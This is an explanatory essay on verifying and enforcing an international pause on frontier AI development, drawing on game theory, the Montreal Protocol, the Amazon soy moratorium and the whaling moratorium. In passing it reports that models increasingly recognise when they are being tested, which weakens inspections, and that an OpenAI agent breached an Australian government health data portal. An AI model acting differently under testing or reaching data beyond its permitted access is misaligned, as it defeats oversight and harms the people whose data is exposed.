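Violations of a limit on research are harder to detect than violations of a limit on chips, because chips come from a few factories, while people can develop ideas with very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let an owner keep up to 16 H100-equivalents unregistered.

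Inspectors would also have to judge which experiments are forbidden. The same experiment might make a model cheaper to run, safer or more capable, and the researchers running it may not know which in advance. Limits on chips avoid this problem because an H100 counts toward the limit whatever its owner intends.

Detecting violations is easier because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters to test them. It also helps that probably at most tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. In his paper, Scher guesses that making such research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative.

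He lists 28 possible measures. For finding secret projects, he has the most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, but also lists interviews and internationally approved search warrants. Known AI companies could register research plans in advance and have several employees from different divisions certify that no forbidden work is taking place. This would be cheap, but a skilled cheat could get around it. AI tools could also scan all of a company's code for new training methods, if inspectors could be sure the tools had checked all the code and classified it correctly.

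The draft agreement's list of approved training methods would make secret research less useful. A secret team could develop a better method on a few hidden chips but couldn't use it on the large monitored clusters where it would matter most. Inspectors could also test models for unexplained improvements. A surprising score would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation, because tests are imperfect and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

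Detecting violations becomes much harder once AI does most of the research. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but few human researchers, so there would be hardly anyone to interview or to blow the whistle. Inspectors would have to check what people were asking models to do on every cluster large enough to run a capable model. METR's finding that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic suggests that a regime built around watching human researchers might not work for long. Scher is uncertain how easy it will be to verify limits on research.

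### Would inspection expose secrets?

Companies and governments have good reasons to fear inspectors. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A Chinese inspector at an American AI company could learn training methods worth billions of dollars or notice weaknesses in its security. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement.

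Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are already leaking. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and a determined state can bribe employees or break into networks. This is a fair point about general methods but less convincing about model weights, which companies are trying harder to protect. Inspectors also don't need copies of the weights to see what a company is training.

They also argue that a country that refused inspection would struggle to hide its AI projects or protect them from theft and sabotage. The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence against relying on that difficulty. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments didn't learn its true scale for well over a decade.

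Better tools could reduce how much inspectors learn about developers' secrets. For example, an automated review might flag code that contains a new training method without showing inspectors the code. Some of these tools still need research, so a regime that began soon would expose more secrets at first. A halt would also lower the commercial value of some secrets, since nobody could legally use them in a large training run, although they would remain valuable to anyone planning to cheat.

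### The surveillance objection

Critics also worry about how a long pause would affect the wider public. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if technology ever made mass destruction easy for individuals, preventing it might require governments to monitor everyone all the time. A pause could move toward such monitoring if better training methods allowed smaller groups to do dangerous work. Scher's list already includes software that monitors employees, lie detectors, sting operations and workplaces that ban researchers' personal devices. He warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

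Supporters answer that the rules would directly affect few people, since hardly anyone owns enough chips at home to have to register them and the closest monitoring would fall on people at known AI companies. Monitoring AI models instead of employees would raise fewer legal and moral objections. Choussat and Khoja add that a modest intervention now could prevent a much harsher one after a disaster. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism but think that racing to superintelligence creates more.

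Monitoring models would still affect the public, because automated systems would have to check users' questions and the models' answers for signs of forbidden research. AI companies already scan for some dangerous uses, but international inspectors would need proof that the scanning covered every large service. A government could then use the same system to look for political dissent.

The objection is therefore stronger against some pauses than others. A two-year halt on the largest training runs could rely mostly on monitoring big data centres and a handful of companies. A ban lasting decades, with limits on research and a threshold that falls as methods improve, would require monitoring many more people and machines.

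## Getting rivals to join and making cheating unprofitable

Inspectors can report a violation, but there is no world government to punish it. One country can take another to the International Court of Justice, but according to FAO, the United Nations food agency, nobody can force the accused country to defend itself or accept a penalty. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning each country does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating.

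The economist Scott Barrett applied this idea to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and found that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. *A Theory of International Co-operation* proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but the limit ranges from below three to at least 200, depending on the problem. Frontier AI has only two leading powers, which helps, but even two may be too many if the gain from cheating is large.

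Economists often call a treaty stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, a test that *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* also uses. A treaty can pass this test and still be too small to be useful. Designers therefore try to change the incentives so that outsiders keep joining until everyone who matters is a member.

### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a country gains $G$ if it cheats and nobody finds out in time, and loses $L$ if the others catch it early enough to respond. If $p$ is the chance that they catch it, the country can expect $(1-p)G - pL$ from cheating and nothing from complying. Compliance pays when

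$$p \ge \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If a cheat gains 10 by escaping detection and loses 30 if caught, inspectors need at least a 25% chance of catching it to deter cheating. If the loss is only 5, they need at least a 67% chance. The table also includes a gain of 100, which is closer to what a government might expect from winning a race to superintelligence.

| Detection needed | Loss of 5 | Loss of 30 | Loss of 90 |
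|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10 | 67% | 25% | 10% |
| Gain of 100 | 95% | 77% | 53% |

If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding a hidden site each month, their overall chance of finding it would pass 25% in three months and 67% in eleven. But a site with 1,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit within a month, when the chance of detection is still only 10%, so the penalty would have to be nine times the gain to remove the incentive to cheat.

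False accusations weaken deterrence, because a country that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. Suppose inspectors catch 30% of cheats but wrongly accuse 10% of compliant countries. If undetected cheating gains a country 10 and the penalty is 30, a country loses 2 on average by cheating and 3 by complying. Cheating is then the better choice, even though the detection rate is above 25%, the break-even rate when there are no false accusations.

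The other members must also be willing to impose the penalty. Sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, and after a violation everyone may prefer to forgive the cheat and start again. A government that foresees this has little reason to fear punishment. One of Barrett's two models is therefore limited to treaties whose punishments the members would still want to carry out after a violation.

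### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty that solved these problems. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries took part in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it.

Those countries started with several advantages. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* also mentions that reasonable substitutes were available, that scientists strongly agreed, and that the public easily understood the danger of skin cancer. Above all, most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting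 CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined. In the AI race model, by contrast, a country that pauses alone gets the worst result.

Countries outside the Montreal Protocol could still have profited by making CFCs for everyone else. The members therefore agreed to stop trading the chemicals, and later some products containing them, with non-members. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 5 units, and staying out costs it 0.1 units in lost trade for each member. With 20 members, staying out costs only 2 units, so the country has no reason to join. With more than 50 members, staying out costs more than 5 units, and joining is the better choice. *Earth stewardship* describes this as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each country wants to take part if enough others do. The drafters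 also had the treaty take effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of world CFC use had ratified it, so that early members would not be alone.

India was planning to produce more CFCs and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. It changed its mind in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and members were offering to help pay for the phase-out, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The members had created a fund for poorer countries in 1990, which has since approved more than $4 billion in aid. Developing countries also got about ten extra years to comply.

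*Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) attributes the treaty's success to equity, flexibility and accountability. The fund and the extra time made the treaty fairer to poorer countries. It was flexible because members could vote to tighten the schedule for a listed chemical without waiting for every country to ratify the change. The original treaty would only have halved CFC use by the late 1990s, but members later agreed to end that use by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere.

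They also held one another to account without driving violators out. In 1995 Russia said it would miss the deadline. The other members restricted its exports, and donors then paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000.

Countries have phased out about 99% of the listed chemicals, despite some cheating, such as the illegal use of CFC-11 in China. In 2022 a United Nations scientific panel expected the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

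An AI treaty would share some of these advantages. There are few frontier developers, and countries in the chip supply chain have something that outsiders need. But AI companies have no good substitute for frontier training. They can keep selling today's models, which is enough for many customers but not for a company or government that wants to win the AI race. Excluding a country from trade also works best when the country is small. Members would find it harder to give up trade with the United States or China, and the treaty would have little purpose if either stayed out.

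### The Amazon soy moratorium

The Amazon soy moratorium shows how much companies can achieve without a treaty, and how easily a government can undo it. In 2006 Greenpeace linked the American traders Cargill, Bunge and ADM to deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon. Within months, trade associations whose members handled 90% of the region's soy announced that their members would not buy soy grown on land cleared after July 2006, a cut-off they later moved to July 2008. The pledge was initially for two years, but they kept renewing it and in 2016 made it indefinite.

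A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies ran the checks. Each year it compared maps of soy fields with the government's satellite records of deforestation and compiled a list of farms that had broken the rules. Traders had to check the list before buying. A farmer who cleared forest for soy therefore risked losing nearly every buyer.

Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, estimated how much forest the moratorium had saved. Deforestation was already falling before 2006, partly because of government policy, so comparing the years before and after would have overstated the moratorium's effect. Instead, they measured how much more deforestation declined on land suitable for soy than on other land in the Amazon, and compared that difference with the same difference in the neighbouring Cerrado, a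 savannah region that the moratorium did not cover.

The moratorium cut deforestation on suitable Amazon land by an estimated 35%, with a margin of error of 16 points. Over ten years, it saved an estimated 18,000 square kilometres of forest, give or take 9,000, which was about a quarter of the total decline in deforestation on such land. The effect was largest where the working group monitored the land and farmers had entered their property in a public land register. The moratorium had no measurable effect where both conditions were absent.

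Heilmayr and his co-authors found no sign that deforestation had moved just across the boundary into the Cerrado, but could not rule out that it had moved further away. In 2022 Nelson Villoria and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that displacement within Brazil offsets 43% to 50% of the forest saved by commitments of this kind.

Many farmers resented the soy moratorium because Brazilian law let them clear 20% of their Amazon land. In 2024 the state of Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy producer, passed a law denying tax benefits to companies in agreements that restricted the expansion of farming. Brazil's competition regulator was also investigating the traders as a possible cartel, and in 2025 it ordered them to suspend the agreement from January 2026. A Supreme Court judge froze the cartel cases in November 2025, but the tax law took effect at the start of 2026. On 5 January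 the soy processors' association withdrew so that its companies could keep their tax benefits. No law had required it to leave, as a Greenpeace campaigner points out in Brasil 247's *Processadoras de soja deixam acordo sobre desmatamento na Amazônia* (2026).

In August the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was lawful and ended the cartel cases, though one judge said he considered it a cartel, according to TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*. The court also upheld the state tax laws. AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026) notes that the processors' association welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense.

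Ending the soy moratorium could lead to another 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, according to a study in *Science* described in Agência Brasil's *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode ampliar destruição da Amazônia* (2026). The study's authors include staff of WWF and Greenpeace, which supported the moratorium. The study also found that the moratorium had not reduced the prices farmers received, which is evidence against the cartel accusation.

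Chipmakers and cloud companies could make a similar agreement not to supply developers who exceed a training limit. They too control most of their market, and refusing to supply a violator would penalize it immediately. But the soy traders depended on government data to detect violations, and a single state could make membership too expensive. A government that opposed an AI pause could do the same through taxes or public contracts, even if the courts found the agreement legal.

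### Rewards and penalties for AI

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement in which the United States and China would use their influence to bring in other countries. They suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused to join could face economic sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

Access to AI is a useful reward only while members control something others want. A company can quickly cut off a customer's cloud access to its model, but it can't take back weights the customer has downloaded. Xi Jinping, China's president, has urged countries to use open-source AI and offered developing nations help with it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A promise of access becomes less valuable as those free models improve.

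Chips give members more lasting influence, because buyers need replacements every few years. But the United States has already used much of this influence over China by withholding its best chips. It could offer them as a reward for joining a pause, but they would also help China train a frontier model if the agreement collapsed. Inference-only chips would be a safer reward, if designers could make them work.

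Export controls also give a country a reason to make its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy because China was trying to build its own supply chain. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

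Broader trade sanctions have a mixed record. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged that about a third of the cases they studied, mostly from the twentieth century, had at least partly succeeded. Robert Pape re-examined 40 cases that an earlier version of their data counted as successes, and accepted only five. Both counts may understate the value of threats, since a country that gives in early never faces the sanctions. The United States has used trade threats against whaling states. But a large country can retaliate, as China did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths in response to American trade measures. The two governments later agreed to a truce.

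### The use of force

The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow members to disrupt the development of superintelligence as a last resort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where they work, wrote more bluntly in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another in this way even without a treaty. A state that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, and attack its data centres if that failed.

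A credible threat of force would greatly increase the loss from getting caught, but it would also make mistakes far more dangerous. Inspectors might mistake permitted work for a forbidden training run, and a false-alarm rate that is tolerable when the penalty is trade sanctions would be too high when the penalty is an airstrike. Countries that feared an attack would also have reason to bury their data centres or spread their chips over many sites, which would make violations harder to detect.

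Past attacks on nuclear sites have had different results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's research suggests that the attack pushed Iraq into a larger and more secret weapons programme. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, but an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so each government might doubt that the other would carry out a threat to attack. A threat of sabotage is more believable because sabotage is less risky for the attacker, but it may only delay the project.

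### Would repetition sustain a pause?

A country may keep to a pause without a formal penalty if it expects cheating to end cooperation. In Mint, Eichengreen and his co-authors argue that the United States and China are in a repeated game, so the losses after an agreement collapses could outweigh the immediate gain from breaking it.

The payoffs from the race model give a simple example if each one now covers a single year. Two countries that pause get 5 each. A country that cheats gets 7 for one year, after which both race and get 1 each year. Let $\delta$ be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. The pause is worth $5/(1-\delta)$ to each country, and cheating is worth $7 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Compliance pays when

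$$\delta \ge \frac{7-5}{7-1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Even a fairly impatient government would therefore comply. But $\delta$ also depends on how likely the agreement is to survive. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. A ten-year AI pause would have to survive at least one change of American president. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that leaders may not be patient enough.

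Critics can reply that a decisive lead would let a cheater escape later punishment. A country with far better AI might be able to disable its rivals' weapons or grow so rich that their sanctions no longer mattered. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9, which makes the pause worth 50 and ordinary cheating worth 16. If cheating also has a chance $q$ of winning a permanent lead worth 10 a year, its expected value is $16 + 81q$, and it becomes the better choice when $q$ is above 42%. If the lead is worth 20 a year, a 20% chance is enough.

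Supporters of a pause can argue that $q$ would be much lower. Eichengreen and his co-authors expect a run well beyond today's frontier to need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The cheat would have to convince inspectors throughout the run that the chips were doing permitted work. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that hiding such a run could become easier as training methods improve. The value of the lead is also disputed, because a government that expected to lose control of its own superintelligence would gain nothing by building it first.

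### Where governments stand

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the dangers of AI, but not to limit training. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their September summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

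Even that will take some work. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* that each country would first need to make its AI companies report incidents to their own government. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be near the most the relationship will allow, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

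On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Six days after Bessent's speech, the United States announced new chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

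Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. On the same day Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence.

Xi has called for international cooperation and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". This is closer to support for common rules, but it isn't support for a pause. His proposals for open-source models and shared cloud computing would help more countries develop AI. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

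Other governments are not part of this dialogue, although they face the same danger. Australia, for example, said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Some of these governments would also have to help enforce a pause, especially those whose companies make chips or chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement whose council would at first include only the United States and China, but could later admit countries with significant influence over AI.

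### The rivalry objection

Many opponents of a pause believe that pausing would let a rival take the lead. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American companies needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said were already being used in cyberattacks. The argument is strongest against a pause by one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think another country would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

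A joint pause could still favour China if Chinese violations were harder to detect. They might be, because American employees can talk to journalists or sue their employers more safely than Chinese employees can. Suppose a violator gains 10 if undetected and loses 30 if caught, and inspectors would catch 60% of American violations but only 15% of Chinese ones. The penalty would deter the United States from cheating, but not China. Deterring China too would require better access for inspectors or a penalty of at least 57.

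China also has reason to fear an American violation. If China secretly used a tenth of its roughly 1.1 million frontier AI chips, it would have about as many as OpenAI needed to train GPT-6 Astra, though many would be older and slower. American companies have far more chips, so they could secretly use that many with a much smaller share of theirs, or train a much larger model. The United States therefore has more reason to worry about hidden violations, while China has more reason to worry about how quickly American companies could pull ahead if the agreement broke down.

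## Exemptions and opt-outs: the whaling moratorium

A government that dislikes a restriction can stay out or cheat, but it may do better by joining and using an exemption. Negotiators grant exemptions to protect useful work and to win over reluctant members, and each one lets somebody legally continue the restricted activity. The moratorium on commercial whaling has had several exemptions since the 1980s, and records show how many whales hunters killed under each.

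### The 1982 vote

In 1972 the United States banned trade in whale products, and a United Nations conference recommended a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission, whose quotas had already failed to protect most large whales, rejected the proposal. Countries that opposed whaling then joined the commission, which had 37 members by 1982. Herzog and Parson recount that in July of that year the commission voted 25 to 7 for a moratorium, with 5 abstentions. The measure needed three-quarters of the votes cast and got 78%.

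The members set every commercial catch limit to zero, starting with the 1985/86 Antarctic season and the 1986 season elsewhere, and promised a review by 1990. The commission's scientists reported in 1990 that some stocks could support a hunt, but most members refused to raise any limit until they agreed on rules to enforce it. They never agreed on those rules, so the limits are still zero.

### Legal ways to keep whaling

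Under the 1946 whaling treaty, a decision does not bind a member that objects within 90 days. Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union and Peru all objected to the moratorium, though Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections. Norway stopped commercial whaling after 1987 and resumed in 1993. Iceland had not objected in time, so it left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium. Some members dispute whether the reservation was legal.

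The treaty also lets each government issue its own permits to kill whales for scientific research. The government sets the number of whales, and whalers may sell the meat. Japan started its Antarctic research programme in 1987/88, the first season after it gave up commercial whaling there.

Indigenous and other local communities may hunt whales for subsistence, mainly in Greenland, Alaska and the Russian Far East. The commission sets the catch limits for these hunts, so the hunters' own governments cannot set them alone.

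The table adds up the yearly figures in the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches since 1986*, which run from the 1985/86 season to 2018/19.

| Route | Who sets the limit | Whales killed | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | The objecting government | 25,612 | Norway 14,037, Soviet Union 6,056, Japan 5,519 |
| Reservation | Iceland | 1,305 | Iceland |
| Research permit | The government issuing it | 18,479 | Japan 17,559 |
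| Subsistence | The commission | 11,069 | Communities in Greenland, Alaska and Russia |

Whalers killed about 700,000 whales in the 1960s, more than in any other decade. Excluding subsistence hunting, they killed 6,361 in 1986 (counting the Antarctic season that began that year) and 288 in 1991. The number then rose to 1,921 in 2005, mostly because Japan expanded its research programmes and Norway had resumed commercial whaling. In 2018 it was 1,246.

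### American pressure

Japan gave up its objection because the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, according to Statista's *Whaling*. A 1979 law required the American government to cut a country's fishing allocation by at least half if it officially found that the country was undermining the commission. Japan's catch in American waters was worth far more than its whale catch. In 1984 Japan agreed to end commercial whaling, and the United States agreed not to impose the penalty. Conservation groups sued to force the American government to apply the law, but the Supreme Court upheld the agreement by five votes to four.

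The threat to withdraw fishing access soon lost its force. American boats were taking over the fishing grounds, and by 1988 the United States had cut foreign allocations to almost nothing for reasons unrelated to whaling. When it penalised Japan that year over research whaling, Japan had hardly any access left to lose.

An older law allows the president to restrict imports from countries that American officials find are undermining conservation agreements. Officials have made that finding against Japan, Norway and Iceland, but no president has restricted trade over whaling. In 2016 the United States was still only urging Norway and Iceland to stop, as Terra Daily's *Whaling* reported.

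### What counts as science

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010 over the second phase of Japan's Antarctic research. Japan had planned to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. In March 2014 the court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that Japan had to stop.

The judges accepted that the programme could broadly be called scientific research, but they also asked whether Japan was killing the whales for the purposes of that research. They decided that Japan's own opinion could not settle this, so they tested whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for achieving its stated aims. They didn't try to establish what officials privately wanted, and they held that selling the meat did not by itself make the research a pretence.

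Several facts counted against Japan. It had not seriously studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. It had doubled the minke target from the programme's first phase without a convincing scientific reason. Japan kept the same research aims and targets even though its whalers killed only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks over eight seasons, and the yearly minke catch had fallen to 103 by 2012/13. The programme had no end date. After killing about 3,600 minkes, Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's objectives.

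The ruling had a limited effect. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season, then began a new programme with a target of 333 minkes a year. An expert panel convened by the commission said Japan had not demonstrated a need to kill the whales. Japanese whalers killed 333 to 335 in each of the next four seasons. In 2015 Japan also stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine life, which made a second case much harder to bring.

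In 2018 the commission rejected Japan's proposal to allow commercial hunting of plentiful species. Japan left the commission in June 2019, resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and stopped whaling in the Antarctic. It has since caught roughly 300 whales a year, about half of the 640 it caught in its last full year of whaling under research permits.

### Did the exemptions ruin the moratorium?

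Critics argue that the exemptions let determined whaling states ignore the moratorium. *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986. Defenders of the exemptions reply that without them these countries would have left the International Whaling Commission much sooner and hunted without any limits, whereas the industry in fact shrank.

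Japan's Antarctic catch fell from 1,941 whales to 273 between the 1986/87 and 1987/88 seasons, and the Soviet catch there fell from 3,028 to zero. Demand for whale meat could hardly have collapsed that fast, so most of this drop must have come from the moratorium and the American pressure behind it.

Later, demand mattered more. Norway allowed its whalers to take 1,278 minke whales in 2018, but they caught only 454. Around 2011, Japanese auctions failed to sell about three-quarters of the meat offered from the North Pacific research hunt. Before the moratorium, Norway had sold most of its whale products to Japan, according to the Animal Welfare Institute, another campaign group. An international ban on trade in whale products cut off that market in the 1980s. By the time Norway resumed exports under a reservation to the ban, few customers seem to have been left. The institute says Norway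 shipped little more than 230 tonnes in 15 years.

The recovery of whale stocks is weaker evidence for the moratorium than it looks, because most of the species that recovered already had protection.

| Stock | Protected from commercial whaling since | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Gray whales, eastern North Pacific | 1940s | Reached about 27,000 in 2016, then fell by around half, probably from lack of food |
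| Humpbacks, western South Atlantic | 1963 | Grew from about 450 in the 1950s to about 25,000, close to the original number |
| Blue whales, Antarctic | Mid-1960s | Grew from about 360 in 1973 to about 2,300 in 1998, roughly 1% of the original number |
| Fin whales, worldwide | 1976 in most oceans | Roughly doubled, to about 100,000 adults |
| Minke whales, Antarctic | 1986 | Estimated at 720,000 in the late 1980s and 515,000 about a decade later, though the difference may be chance |

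The end of large-scale Soviet cheating in the 1970s probably helped the first four stocks more than the 1982 vote did. The moratorium helped mainly by stopping whalers from returning to each species as it recovered. The International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*, which continues the record to 2022, lists no blue whale catches.

Subsistence hunting did little harm. Alaskan hunters took dozens of bowhead whales in a typical year, yet the population they hunted grew from about 5,000 in 1978 to about 17,000 in 2011. The commission knew the hunters' quota and could compare it with a survey of the stock.

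On the whole, the exemptions weakened the moratorium without destroying it, and there is little sign that they prevented something worse. Iceland killed no whales during its ten years outside the commission and resumed whaling after it rejoined. Japan's catch fell when it left the commission. Both countries had few buyers for the meat, so leaving did less harm than it would have in a booming industry. Companies that want to train frontier models have plenty of customers and investors, so a country's exit from an AI training regime could do more harm.

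### Exemptions from an AI pause

The whaling treaty let each government decide whether its own whaling was scientific. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses new models for research has the same weakness, because the company decides which projects qualify for the safety exemption.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would instead give that decision to the head of its technical body, who could approve exemptions for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work judged safe. The United States and China could each veto an exemption. Exemptions could allow supervised training runs above the general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement would treat any unapproved run that broke its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever reason the developer gave.

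The people approving exemptions could still use the court's questions about whaling. They could ask whether a project needs the restricted method, how its leaders decided how much to use it, whether the work done matches the plan, and what it has produced.

| Exemption | Benefit it keeps | Likely abuse | Test of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Knowledge needed to end the pause | Improving capabilities under a safety label | Could a smaller or existing model answer the question, and do the results justify the computing? |
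| Medicine and other narrow systems | Drugs, diagnosis, safer vehicles | Training a general model on some medical data | Does the model lack ability outside its field? |
| Running existing models | Services people already use | Automated AI research, or making training data | Are the weights unchanged, and does the work match customers' requests? |
| Small academic runs | Teaching and basic science | Splitting up a large project, or testing better training methods | Do separate runs share code, staff or funding? |
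| Military work | States' willingness to join | Secret frontier training | Do power use and network traffic rule out training? |

#### Safety research

Suppose a laboratory asks to use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model for testing whether a new method can detect deception. Reviewers should ask why a model trained with a tenth of that compute wouldn't be enough. If the laboratory then studied only a few of the planned cases but still wanted the full-sized model, the reviewers would have reason to doubt its stated purpose, as the judges did when Japan missed its whale targets without revising its research.

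Some researchers hope to have AI do most of the safety research. That might require models more capable than any that exist, so an exemption large enough to allow them could defeat the pause. Scher and colleagues doubt that early versions of such models could solve the problem, or that people could trust them to try. Supporters of automated safety research could answer that, without more capable models, progress might be too slow for the pause ever to end.

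#### Medicine and other narrow systems

Many narrow systems need less computation than the draft would restrict. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for about 11 days on 64 of Google's TPU v3 chips. Even at their full rated speed of 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they could have performed only

$$64 \times (1.23 \times 10^{14}) \times (9.5 \times 10^5) \approx 7.5 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP},$$

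which is below the level at which the draft requires approval. Larger biological models would need an exemption. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, reported using slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train its protein model ESM3 in 2024.

The draft also permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, if it does not advance general abilities. But a narrow model can still be dangerous. One that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin, so proof that it can't write software or plan a project would not show that it is safe.

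#### Existing models and small runs

Inspectors could check that a company was running only an approved model by comparing its weights with a registered copy, but finding out what the model was doing would be harder. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much through their own work. METR's later evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic makes this exemption riskier.

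Exempting all small runs avoids arguments about their purpose. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²² FLOP takes an H100 about 7,000 hours, or about $14,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Much university work would fit within that limit. But a small run can test a training method that somebody else later uses in a large one. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers as well, but not if dangerous models have already spread or become cheap to train.

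#### Military work

Military data centres are the hardest case because governments are least willing to open them to inspectors. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. They acknowledge that treating these sites differently could make the agreement look unfair.

Another approach is to cap the exempt quantity, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Each country may keep up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection, which limits the damage if a government lies about its purpose. A similar cap would be difficult to set for AI, because 1,000 uninspected H100s could reach the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit within a month, and a much smaller allowance would not cover many military uses. Military chips would therefore need some form of monitoring, even if inspectors never saw the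 data.

A mistaken exemption would also matter more in AI than it did in whaling. Norway's whalers take a few hundred minkes a year from a stock of more than 100,000, but one exempted training run could produce the model that a pause was meant to prevent. The International Court of Justice stopped Japan's research programme nine years after it began, whereas an AI regime would have to judge most exemptions before the work started.

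An AI agreement would also have to account for what a member could do after leaving. Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's council limit yearly chip production, partly to prevent countries from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing. The whole council would have to consent to any sale of chipmaking equipment, even between members, and would consider how likely the buyer was to leave.

### The benefits a pause gives up

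Many people object to a pause because better AI could save lives and make people richer. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested that powerful AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Nobody knows whether he is right, and drugs would still need clinical trials. But if he is even partly right, some patients who could have lived would die during a long pause.

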